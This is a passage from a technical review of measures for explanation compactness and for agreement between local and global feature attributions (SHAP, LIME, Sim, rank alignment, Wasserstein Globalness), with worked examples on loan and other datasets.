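Effective complexity tries only the sets that the attributions put at the top. A smaller set might do the job, and a stricter approach is to search for it among all possible sets. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets of features called sufficient reasons. A set $S$ is sufficient for the prediction $f(x)$ with probability $\delta$ if

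$$\Pr_{z}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

If we draw a random applicant $z$ who matches $x$ on the features in $S$, the model makes the same decision for $z$ as for $x$ with at least that probability. This addresses Lomuscio and colleagues' worry that the model might decide differently given only the features the user sees.

In the bank example, suppose that 90% of applicants have a sufficient income, 50% have a clean record, and the two are independent. For an approved applicant, fixing the clean record preserves the decision with probability 0.9, while fixing the income preserves it with probability 0.5. The record alone is therefore a sufficient reason if we require 90% certainty, but we need both features if we require 95%. For an applicant refused because of their record, the record alone guarantees the decision.

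The "smallest" explanation can mean one from which nothing can be dropped, or the shortest one available. Suppose the bank also approves anyone with a guarantor, and an applicant has a guarantor, a sufficient income and a clean record. Income and record together guarantee approval, and neither can be dropped, so Bassan and colleagues call that set subset-minimal. It is not the shortest explanation, because the guarantor alone is also enough. No smaller set works, so the guarantor alone is cardinally minimal.

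Finding these sets is often NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bassan and colleagues found that explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one prediction. For the whole model, they average the probability above over all applicants $x$. The table gives their results and earlier ones they build on.

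| Type of set | For one prediction | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be dropped | NP-hard, even for decision trees | Polynomial time for decision trees, and for any black box if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset |
| Fewest features | No method can guarantee to come within any bounded factor of the smallest size | Within a constant factor of the smallest size, given a fixed dataset |

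The difference arises because fixing one more of an applicant's features can make the explanation worse. One applicant was refused because of the record, despite a sufficient income. With nothing fixed, the bank refuses a random applicant with probability 0.55. Fixing the sufficient income lowers that to 0.50, because a good income counts against refusal. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore get stuck at a set where removing any one feature fails, even though removing two at once would work.

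This can't happen with the average over all applicants. In the same example, two applicants who match on the fixed features get the same decision with probability 0.505 when nothing is fixed, 0.55 when income is fixed, 0.91 when the record is fixed, and 1 when both are. Fixing more features never lowers this probability, so we can drop features one at a time and stop when no more can be dropped.

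*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* reverses the task by fixing the number of features, $k$, and looking for the set of at most that size that best determines the model's decisions overall. It also argues against relying on a fixed dataset, which covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs when there are many features. Its method instead runs the black box on chosen inputs, and works for features that are independent of each other and take a limited number of values. The running time depends on $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so it is manageable only for short explanations. For an explanation of four features with three values each and a permitted error of 0.1, this quantity is already about 200 million.

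In experiments with neural networks, this method found the best set more often than a greedy search that adds one feature at a time, especially for larger $k$. A greedy search can fail when features interact. For example, if a model approves an applicant when exactly one of two equally common conditions holds, knowing both conditions determines the decision, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it. A greedy search therefore has no basis for adding either one first.

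The paper also points out that the number of features understates how much there is to learn from a global explanation. Four features with three values each divide applicants into 81 groups, and a reader may need to know the usual decision in each. This problem does not arise for a single prediction, since the applicant belongs to only one group. But the smallest set of features is hard to find for a single prediction, and a short list of SHAP values is not guaranteed to be such a set.

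### When the arrangement matters

Entropy and the Gini index ignore the order of the features. This is harmless for tables, where the order of the columns is usually arbitrary. For images, the features are pixels and the explanation is a heatmap. Shuffling the attributions among the pixels would turn a highlighted bird into random dots without changing either measure.

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure that takes position into account, Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C). They keep the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute attributions and join them up with the shortest possible network of lines, the minimum spanning tree. They also draw the tightest convex outline around all the selected pixels. With $|V|$ selected pixels, a tree of length $L_T$ and an outline of area $A$, the measure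 is

$$\text{MST-C} = C \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L_T}$$

where $C$ is a scaling constant. A high score means that the selected pixels lie close together and within a small part of the image. Every heatmap of a given size has the same number of selected pixels, so differences in the score come entirely from their arrangement.

Mesgari and colleagues looked for pairs of heatmaps that scored almost the same on older measures. One pair had entropies of 9.13 and 9.21 but MST-C scores of 117 and 106. Another had Gini indices of 0.83 and 0.88, and the heatmap with the lower index, whose values were less concentrated, had the more compact arrangement, with an MST-C score of 148 against 122. A third pair had effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176, computed with the Quantus version of that measure. This pair shows more about the measure's threshold than about the heatmaps, because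 a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and the count included practically all of them.

These are selected examples. Across 250 images, MST-C tended to rise with the Gini index and fall with entropy, with a correlation as high as 0.85 for one combination of method and model. Position therefore adds information, but concentrated heatmaps are often spatially compact too.

MST-C has its own bias, towards blobs. Grad-CAM, which calculates a coarse grid of attributions (typically 7 by 7) and enlarges it to fit the image, scored 265 on one network, while integrated gradients scored 116. When Mesgari and colleagues made another method's heatmaps progressively coarser, the score peaked well after the point where they thought the heatmaps looked best. They also found no consistent relationship between MST-C and measures of whether a heatmap is correct. They claim only that MST-C captures legibility,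 which they consider a precondition for understanding, and they have not yet tested it with users.

### Fixing the length first

Whichever measure we choose, leaving things out of an explanation can improve its score. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF in 2021, a software framework that deals with this by limiting length instead of scoring it. The user chooses the maximum number of features, $K$, and LEAF measures how good the explanation is at that length. LIME accepts such a limit directly, but SHAP gives a value to every feature, so LEAF keeps only the $K$ largest.

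LEAF then measures four qualities:

- Local concordance is how close the shortened explanation comes to the model's output for this input. A gap of 0.05 gives a score of 0.95.
- Local fidelity is how well the explanation predicts the model's decisions on similar, artificially generated inputs.
- Reiteration similarity is how much the selected features overlap when the method explains the same prediction again.
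- Prescriptivity is how well the explanation works as advice. LEAF changes the input just enough that, according to the explanation, it reaches the boundary between the two decisions, and checks how close the model's actual output is to that boundary.

In one example, a random forest used ten features to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine, and its output for one person was 0.72. SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction only if we keep them all. The top four came to 0.67, a concordance of about 0.95, while LIME's concordance averaged 0.78. SHAP also chose the same four features in all 50 repetitions, which LIME did not. LIME scored higher on local fidelity, 0.76 against 0.38, but the paper notes that this measure may favour LIME, since LIME fits its explanations to the same kind of artificial inputs that the measure uses.

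SHAP was less stable on datasets with more features. With its default settings, Kernel SHAP evaluates every subset of features only if there are about eleven features or fewer. With more features, it samples subsets, and on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, the top four or eight features sometimes changed between runs. All of Lomuscio and colleagues' datasets have enough features for this to happen, so a feature close to their threshold could be relevant in one run and irrelevant in another, which would change XCP even if the model stayed the same.

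LEAF can also help someone choose between models by showing how many features each model's explanations need to be accurate and stable enough. On the caffeine data, SHAP's concordance rose with $K$ for all six kinds of model tested. But for two black boxes, a neural network and a support vector machine, local fidelity stayed poor at every explanation length tested, with both LIME and SHAP. Measuring compactness alone would not have revealed this problem.

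## How else can agreement between local and global explanations be measured?

Computing Sim requires choosing which global explanation to use and what counts as a match. Lomuscio and colleagues average the absolute attributions and check which features are above a threshold. Other researchers have made both choices differently, and some compare local explanations with each other instead of with a global one.

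### Which global explanation?

*Summarize with Caution*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, looks at what an average can hide. They trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, and ranked its features in four ways:

- by mean absolute attribution, which is the usual method
- by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution
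- by typical range, the same gap without the top and bottom 5% of attributions
- by the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three.

Capital gain ranked third by mean attribution, at 0.73, well above hours worked per week, at 0.43. But capital gain was in the top three for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. A minority with very large attributions raised the mean, so most people's own explanations would disagree with the global one about this highly ranked feature. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range because a few people had unusually high losses.

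The last ranking has an advantage for measuring agreement because it counts people instead of adding up sizes, so no one person can change it much. The cut-off at three is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges.

The researchers also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the ranking by mean somewhere in their work. Seven of them then examined a model, first with that ranking alone and then with all four. The extra rankings made them less sure that they understood the model, and one was "not sure which one to trust". The seven also found the differences between rankings useful for debugging, but worried about how long it would take to compare them. Seven people are too few to generalize from, but these users had learned something too simple from the ranking by mean, which matters because the case for Sim assumes that users learn from the global explanation what to expect.

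None of the four rankings shows whether a feature raises or lowers predictions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can be important without consistently raising or lowering the output. In their example, the output rises with the square of one feature and linearly with another. If the first feature is symmetric around zero, it can have the highest mean absolute attribution but no overall direction, since large positive and large negative values both raise the output. Kim and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression to the model's outputs and report its coefficients next to the SHAP importances, along with how well the regression fits.

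The signs of these coefficients can't simply be compared with the signs of local attributions, because opposite signs don't always indicate a disagreement about how the model works. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each feature's coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the coefficient for income is positive, income gets a negative attribution for applicants with below-average incomes and a positive one for those with above-average incomes, although the model applies the same rule to both.

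A third option is to have several global explanations, one for each group of similar cases. Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt for homeowners but savings and repayment record for renters. A single list would include all four features, and half of them would be irrelevant to any given applicant. To find such groups, Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measure how much worse the prediction for each row gets when they retrain the model without each feature. They then cluster the rows for which the same features matter, and use each cluster's average as the explanation for all its members. A measure of agreement based on these groups would have to account for how many there are, because agreement would always be perfect with one group per applicant.

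Amoukou and Brunel use a model of the same form to show that SHAP's local explanations are not entirely local. When SHAP calculates a homeowner's attributions, it also runs the model with home ownership treated as missing, and fills in some of the missing values from renters. Savings therefore get some credit even though they don't affect the model's output for homeowners. If half of the applicants are homeowners and the features are independent, a homeowner's savings get a third of the credit that the same savings would get for a renter. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a flaw. It can be defended, because SHAP compares each applicant with the average one, and savings do affect the average output. Either way, SHAP makes homeowners' and renters' explanations look more alike than the rules the model applies to them, which can inflate any measure of agreement based on SHAP.

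### Comparing groups with the whole dataset

Munoz and colleagues keep a single global ranking but compare it with the rankings for subgroups, such as applicants the model approves and those it refuses. If $F_\alpha$ is the set of top features for the whole dataset (the top 20%, say) and $F_\alpha^g$ is the corresponding set for group $g$, then their rank alignment over $G$ groups is

$$R_A = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{|F_\alpha \cap F_\alpha^g|}{|F_\alpha \cup F_\alpha^g|}$$

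The fraction, known as the Jaccard similarity, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of three features each, with two in common, score 2/4, or 0.5. Despite its name, rank alignment does not depend on the order of the features within the lists.

Unlike Sim, the Jaccard similarity doesn't increase when both lists leave out the same feature. In the earlier example, the student's explanation shared no relevant features with the global one, yet Sim was 0.77. The Jaccard similarity would be 0, however many columns there were.

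But a group's ranking is also an average, so it can hide the same differences as the global ranking. For the ten past applicants in the first section, the absolute attributions average 0.05 for income and 0.45 for the repayment record, both among the five the model approved and among the five it refused. These are also the averages for the whole dataset, even though none of the refused applicants has those attributions.

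### Comparing the top features

Another way to compare the explanation of a single prediction with the global explanation is to borrow from research on disagreement between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often methods such as LIME and SHAP disagree about the same prediction. They asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement. Of these, 84% counted different top features, 76% counted different signs, and 72% counted a different order among the top features. Almost all (96%) thought that attribution values were not comparable between methods, because LIME's are coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a total.

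Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures, four of which look at the top $k$ features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that are on both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those that are also in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those that also have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

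Two further measures compare how the explanations rank a set of features that the user picks. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

These measures also work when one of the two explanations is global. In the earlier example with three applicants, the global order was income, record, debt, age, years at address. Applicant B's order was the same, except that debt came before record. For $k=2$, B's feature agreement with the global explanation is 1/2, because B's top two features include debt instead of record. For $k=3$, feature agreement is 1, but rank agreement is only 1/3 because only income is in the same position. The two explanations order nine of the ten pairs of features in the same way. Sign agreement can't be calculated because the global explanation has no signs. The data scientists' objection to comparing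 values does not apply, since both explanations come from SHAP and are in the same units.

Choosing $k$ is easier than choosing a threshold because a user can decide how many features to read. But if only one feature mattered to a prediction, a top-three list will include two that hardly mattered, and their order may be little more than noise.

The possible scores also depend on how $k$ compares with the number of features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used $k=5$ on data about criminal defendants with only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. With $k=4$ and 43 features, random lists would average 0.09. High feature agreement is therefore more impressive in a dataset with many features, whereas a high Sim is less impressive there.

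### Comparing predictions with each other

If the question is whether explanations vary, a global explanation may be unnecessary. Munoz and colleagues have two measures of this kind. For rank consistency, they rank the features separately for each prediction and find each feature's most common rank. The consistency of feature $j$ is

$$C_j = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_j}{D_{\max,j}}$$

where $\bar{D}_j$ is the average distance from the most common rank and $D_{\max,j}$ is the gap between the feature's highest and lowest ranks. The overall score is the average over all features.

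For the three applicants, the record and debt swap places in B's explanation, and age and years at address swap places in C's. All four features get a consistency of 2/3, although the swap in B's explanation involves B's second most important feature and the one in C's involves attributions of 0.001 and 0.002. Income is always first, so its fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. Counting it as 1 gives an overall score of 0.73.

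Dividing by the observed gap can also raise a feature's consistency when its ranks become more spread out. If a feature ranks first for 50 applicants and second for 49, its consistency is 0.51. Adding one applicant for whom it ranks twentieth raises the consistency to 0.96, because the gap grows from 1 to 19 while the average distance barely changes.

Importance stability uses sizes instead of ranks. Each prediction's attributions are first converted to shares that add up to 1. If feature $j$ has an average share of $\mu_j$ and its share has variance $V_j$, then its stability is

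$$S_j = 1 - \frac{V_j}{\mu_j(1-\mu_j)}$$

The denominator is the largest variance possible for a share with that average, reached only if the feature has either all of the importance or none in every explanation. For the ten past applicants, income has a share of 0.1 in five explanations, 0 in four and 0.5 in one. Its average share is 0.1 and the variance is 0.02, so its stability is 1 − 0.02/0.09, or 0.78. The record has the same stability because the two shares always add up to 1.

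A low score is therefore only possible if explanations are very short. For example, a model might use 20 features to make predictions for five equally large groups of applicants, with each group's predictions depending equally on four features that no other group uses. Explanations from different groups then share no features, but importance stability is 0.79. If all 20 features are on the global list, Sim is only 0.2.

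It is also unclear whether higher or lower values are better on these two scales. By their definitions, 1 is the best value for both, but the tables of results list 0 as the ideal. All the values in the tables are below 0.3, and those for importance stability are between 0.01 and 0.12. By the definition, stability that low would mean that nearly every prediction depends on a single feature. Munoz and colleagues probably reported the fractions without subtracting them from 1. Their text doesn't settle this, because it describes the model with the highest rank consistency value as the most variable on one dataset and as having a good result on the other.

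Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compare only predictions with the same label. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of two such inputs, over all pairs:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a local and a global explanation is 1 if their attributions have the same signs and proportions, 0 if the explanations have no features in common, and −1 if they are exact opposites. It does not depend on the overall size of the attributions.

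Comparing explanations only within one label makes sense when the signs of the values matter. SHAP values add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value, so their sums are bound to differ in sign between approved and refused applicants. In the loan example, an approved applicant (+0.05, +0.45) and one refused because of the record (0, −0.50) have a cosine similarity of −0.99, even though the record is decisive for both. When the comparison stays within each label, the average similarity is 0.94.

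Sakib and colleagues applied the score to language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. On the test reviews in one dataset, RoBERTa scored 0.20, BERT 0.11 and DistilBERT 0.006. After they replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the scores fell to 0.18, 0.09 and 0.005. They interpret low scores as unstable reasoning, but the features here are words, and two positive reviews may have few words in common. A model that always relied on words of praise could still get a low score if one review contained "superb" and the other "hilarious". They also don't explain how they line up the words of different reviews. Because the score compares reviews with each other, the drop after paraphrasing doesn't show how much the explanation of any one review changed. The score is easier to interpret for tables, where every row has the same columns.

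### Measuring the spread of all the explanations

Hill and colleagues start from the properties that a measure of "globalness" ought to have. They treat each explanation as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. If a method gives every row the same explanation, all the points coincide, and if the explanations vary, the points form a cloud. They require that:

1. The measure is never negative.
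2. It is continuous, so that the value for a large enough sample approaches the true one.
3. Mixing two sets of explanations never gives a score above the weighted average of their scores.
4. The score is zero exactly when the explanations are spread evenly over the whole space.
5. It is highest when all the explanations are identical.
6. It stays the same if the distances between explanations stay the same, for example when all the points shift together, but it is not blind to changes in those distances.

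The entropy of the whole set of explanations, the obvious measure of their variety, lacks the sixth property. (The previous section used the entropy of the shares within one explanation.) It depends on how common each explanation is but not on how different the explanations are. Hill and colleagues demonstrate this with one-dimensional explanations in two clumps, around −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moves the first clump to around 12, closer to the second. The entropy stays at 2.09, while their own measure rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

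That measure, Wasserstein Globalness, is the distance between the actual explanations and an even spread. One can think of it as the least effort needed to move the points until they are evenly spread:

$$G_p(\mu) = \Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\bigl[d(x,y)^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the set of explanations, shifted to have an average of zero, and $\pi$ is a plan that matches each explanation $x$ with a destination $y$ in the even spread. The infimum selects the plan that moves the explanations least, where $d$ is the distance moved and $p$ sets how heavily long moves count. Dividing by the score for identical explanations puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

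We can work out a small case by hand with $p=1$. Suppose each explanation only lists which of three features, income, record and debt, are relevant. There are eight possible lists, and in an even spread each belongs to an eighth of the applicants. The distance between two lists is the number of features on which they differ, and no shift is needed.

- If everyone has the same list, reaching the even spread takes an average of 1.5 changes per applicant, so the score is 1.5/1.5 = 1.
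- If half have "income" and half have "income, record", it takes 1 change, and the score is 0.67.
- If half have "income" and half have "record, debt", it takes 0.75 changes, and the score is 0.5.

The entropy is the same in the last two cases, although the lists in the last one have nothing in common. The measure does not always distinguish cases this well. In a two-feature example, Hill and colleagues argue that a pair of lists that differ in one feature should score higher than a pair that differ in both, but the calculation gives both pairs the same score.

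For attributions, $d$ is normally the Euclidean distance, so signs and sizes both matter. The even spread fills a ball just large enough to contain the largest explanation from any of the methods being compared. A method whose attributions are all small will therefore look more global than one whose attributions have the same proportions but larger values. Adding a method with very large attributions would also raise the other methods' scores. In tests with larger balls, the scores rose but the order of the methods stayed the same. Users who care only about the order of features can convert the attributions to rankings and use the number of feature pairs that two rankings order differently as the distance.

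### What the experiments found

Hill and colleagues tested the measure by smoothing explanations, or averaging the explanations of many slightly altered copies of an input. Globalness rose with the amount of alteration and came close to 1 at the highest setting. This is expected because heavily smoothed explanations of different inputs become more alike. Averaging can also shrink the attributions, which may account for part of the rise.

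Another test used explanations of 1,000 images, added one class at a time. Globalness generally fell as more classes were added, but it stayed at 1 for SAGE, a method that produces one explanation for the whole dataset.

Hill and colleagues see the measure mainly as a tiebreaker between explanation methods. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they measured faithfulness by starting with a blank image, restoring the most important pixels first and tracking how often the model gave its original answer. Four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on this test, called inclusion AUC, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.5. The methods differed in globalness, and SmoothGrad, a smoothed method, was the most global. Hill and colleagues recommend choosing it, just as one would prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models.

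More global methods were not always more faithful. On data from a survey of 170 people about their marriages, the more global methods were generally more faithful. On two datasets of more complex images, methods with fairly low globalness were more faithful, but those with the lowest globalness did poorly.

Results on a synthetic dataset called Jagged Boundary show most clearly why methods shouldn't always aim for a high globalness score. The dataset has two features and two equally large clusters of points. A different feature separates the classes in each cluster, so the correct explanation is known for every point. SAGE ranks the same feature as most important everywhere, so it must be wrong for one of the clusters. Integrated gradients identified the right feature most often, and its globalness was also the closest to the low globalness of the correct explanations. Hill and colleagues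 therefore describe full globalness as an upper limit, not as a goal for every method.

Estimating the distance can require an impractical number of explanations. One term in their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the number of samples $N$ as $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many samples. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be much smaller, but they acknowledge that the distance is hard to approximate with many features.

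### What each measure counts as agreement

| Measure | What it compares | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | Each prediction with the dataset average | Same features above the threshold and same features below it |
| Rank alignment | Each group's average with the dataset average | Same top features |
| Feature agreement | Two explanations | Same top features |
| Rank agreement | Two explanations | Same top features in the same order |
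| Sign agreement | Two explanations | Same top features with the same signs |
| Rank consistency | All predictions | Same order |
| Importance stability | All predictions | Same relative sizes |
| Explanation Stability Score | Pairs of predictions with the same label | Same relative sizes and signs |
| Wasserstein Globalness | All explanations with an even spread | Same sizes and signs, or same order in the ranking version |

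Only Sim and the top-$k$ measures can show whether the global explanation would have prepared a loan officer for a particular applicant. A bank that wants to know how much its explanations vary overall has more options. When all applicants are described by the same columns, the simplest option that takes signs into account is to compare the explanations for applicants with the same outcome.

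## What kinds of model score well?

Lomuscio and colleagues mention one kind of model that should get a perfect Sim, a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. We need a description of what a model computes that doesn't depend on any explanation of it, both to check this claim and to find out what else raises the two scores.

### Single effects and interactions

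We can write any prediction function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair of features, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1 \dots m}(x)$$

This is a functional decomposition. The term $f_j$ is the main effect of feature $j$ and depends only on that feature. Terms that depend on two or more features are interactions. A model without interactions is additive, and a linear model is an additive model whose main effects are all straight lines.

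There are many ways to divide a function among these terms, so a decomposition needs a further rule to make it unique. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, choose a rule that leads back to SHAP. In the earlier loan example, its terms are the SHAP interaction values already given. An ordinary attribution is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in:

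$$\phi_k = f_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{kj} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m} f_{1 \dots m}$$

An attribution combines a feature's main effect with its share of interactions, and the two can cancel. Hiabu and colleagues give the example $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its attribution is zero. Under XCP, $x_1$ would count as irrelevant to this prediction, even though raising it from 1 to 2 would lower the output by 0.4.

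Hiabu and colleagues suggest measuring importance by adding up the absolute sizes of the terms, so that positive and negative terms don't cancel. But the number of possible terms doubles with each added feature, so an exact calculation is practical only if the model's interactions involve few features at a time, as in a collection of shallow trees.

### Measuring the model instead of its explanations

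*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) uses a decomposition to measure a model's complexity directly. It estimates each feature's main effect with accumulated local effects (ALE), a curve that adds up the average change in the output as the feature increases in small steps, and then calculates three numbers.

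- The number of features used counts every feature that can change a prediction. To find out, they give a sample of rows a different value for one feature and check whether any output changes.
- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the main effects fail to reproduce. It is 0 for an additive model.
- Main effect complexity is roughly how many coefficients it takes to describe a main effect with straight segments, averaged over the features. Features with larger effects count for more. A straight line has a complexity of 1.

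If $f_{\text{main}}$ is the constant plus all the main effects, interaction strength is

$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - f_{\text{main}}(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - f_0\bigr)^2}$$

Unlike XCP and Sim, none of the three measures needs a relevance threshold, but main effect complexity needs a tolerance for how closely the segments must fit. Molnar and colleagues allow 5% of each curve's variance to go unexplained.

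Here are some of their results for models that predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, from 81 features.

| Model | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 81 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 14 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree with two levels | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Random forest | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The linear model gets the simplest possible score on two of the measures but uses every feature. The small tree uses only three features, so the XCP of its explanations is at least 78/81, or 96%, yet its interaction strength is almost as high as the random forest's. A person can read a two-level tree and its interactions in a few seconds, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can make a short tree look complex, because the measures ignore the form of the model.

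The same type of model can also be more or less complex depending on the data. The random forest's interaction strength was 0.06 when predicting bike rentals and 0.30 when predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. If main effects already describe the data well, even a method that can fit interactions may not fit many.

### Does a linear model get a perfect Sim?

Lomuscio and colleagues don't show a calculation for their claim, but we can do one from their definitions. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each feature's coefficient by the applicant's distance from that feature's average, so an applicant close to the average gets an attribution close to zero for that feature.

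Suppose every feature has a standard normal distribution and a coefficient of 0.05. This is a reasonable approximation of the original experiments, which rescaled numerical features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attribution falls below the threshold of 0.01 when the applicant's value is within 0.2 of the mean, about 16% of the time. The mean absolute attribution is 0.04, so every feature is on the global list. An applicant's explanation therefore differs from the list on about 16% of the features on average, and the expected Sim is 0.84.

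The result depends on the coefficient:

| Coefficient | Mean absolute attribution | On the global list? | Applicants who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.004 | No | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | No | 68% |
| 0.013 | 0.010 | Yes | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | Yes | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | Yes | 96% |

Agreement is lowest for features that only just make the list, and it can be especially low if such a feature is a yes-or-no one that is rarely "yes". Lomuscio and colleagues code yes-or-no features as 1 and −1. If 5% of applicants have the value 1 and the coefficient is 0.06, those applicants get an attribution of 0.114 and everyone else gets −0.006. The mean absolute attribution is 0.0114, which puts the feature on the global list, although it is irrelevant to 95% of applicants. A linear model made up only of such features would have an average Sim of 0.05.

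The claim does hold if the coefficients are used as the attributions, because they are the same for every applicant. But Lomuscio and colleagues calculated their scores with SHAP values. Sim is then higher for models whose attributions stay well away from the threshold, and a linear model's attributions often don't.

### A model that switches features

Sim should at least be lower for a model that uses different features for different people. Take a simpler version of the previous section's example, in which a bank judges homeowners by their income and renters by their savings:

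$$f = s \cdot x_1 + (1-s) \cdot x_2$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a homeowner and 0 for a renter, $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings. Half of the applicants own their homes, income and savings both average zero, and all three features are independent. We can again calculate the scores from the definitions.

Income has no effect on the output for a renter, but SHAP still attributes part of the output to it, as Amoukou and Brunel showed for models of this form. In half of the orders, income is added before home ownership, which changes the output by $0.5x_1$ because half of the background rows are homeowners. In the other orders, adding income doesn't change the output, so its average attribution is $0.25x_1$. Savings get $0.75x_2$, and home ownership gets the rest, $0.25(x_2 - x_1)$.

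Nearly all of these attributions count as relevant when the threshold is 0.01 and income and savings follow standard normal distributions. For comparison, the table includes an averaging model, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which applies the same weights to everyone and does not use home ownership.

| | Averaging model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|
| XCP | 34% | 2% |
| Sim | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 0.5 |

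Sim is nearly the same for both models, even though half of the variation in the switching model's output comes from interactions, as measured by Molnar and colleagues' interaction strength. The switching model also has a much higher Sim than the linear model with coefficients of 0.05, but only because its attributions are larger relative to the threshold.

The switching model's XCP of 2% is misleadingly low. Each prediction depends on two of the three features, home ownership and either income or savings, so 33% would be a fair score. The score is lower because SHAP assigns some attribution to the feature that the model isn't using. If unused features had zero attribution, Sim would also fall to 0.67 and the switch would be visible.

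Sim distinguishes the two models only at some scales. If we divide both models' outputs by 20, more of the attributions fall near the threshold, and Sim is 0.60 for the switching model and 0.79 for the averaging one. Even then, someone who doesn't already know the formula can't tell whether a Sim of 0.60 comes from switching or from small coefficients.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a more general result for models that divide the input space into boxes and use a different linear formula in each. SHAP can give credit to a feature whose coefficient is zero in the applicant's box, even if the feature also plays no part in defining the boxes. Neural networks with common activation functions such as ReLU also use a different linear formula in each region, and Amoukou and Brunel see the same problem with them.

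They also tested this on simulated data, using a model that adds up one pair of features or another, depending on the sign of a fifth feature. They set the fifth feature aside and counted how many of the two features being added were among the two with the largest attributions. SHAP found 41% of them and LIME 53%, while R-LOCO, their clustering method from the previous section, found 97%.

SHAP's result looks too low. In this model, a feature's exact SHAP value is 0.75 times the feature's value if the feature is in use and 0.25 times if it is one of the two unused ones, so ranking exact SHAP values by size should find about 80% of the right features. The gap probably comes from how Amoukou and Brunel estimated or scored the attributions. SHAP does give credit to the wrong features, but it seems to rank them highest less often than the experiment suggests.

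R-LOCO can also fail to separate groups in which a feature has opposite effects. Amoukou and Brunel give the example $f = x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$, where the output rises with $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and falls with it if $x_1$ is negative. Both features are equally important in both cases, so R-LOCO, which by default uses only the size of a feature's importance, can't separate the two groups. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the sign of each feature's effect. That remedy isn't available for Sim, which discards the signs. If the two signs of $x_1$ are equally likely and $x_2$ averages zero, SHAP gives each feature exactly half of the output, and Sim is close to 1 even though the effect of $x_2$ reverses.

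### What can anyone learn about a model from its attributions?

We could see these problems because we knew the formulas. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what someone can rule out from the attributions alone.

Suppose a user knows what type of model a bank has, such as a decision tree, and what it predicts for one applicant. Many different trees would make that prediction. An explanation of the prediction rules out the trees that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, the remaining trees can no longer make some combination of predictions that was possible before, and uninformative otherwise.

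They prove three results for exact SHAP values, assuming that the features are continuous:

- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.
- SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose main effects are trees of unlimited depth.
- SHAP is informative for decision trees with a limited depth.

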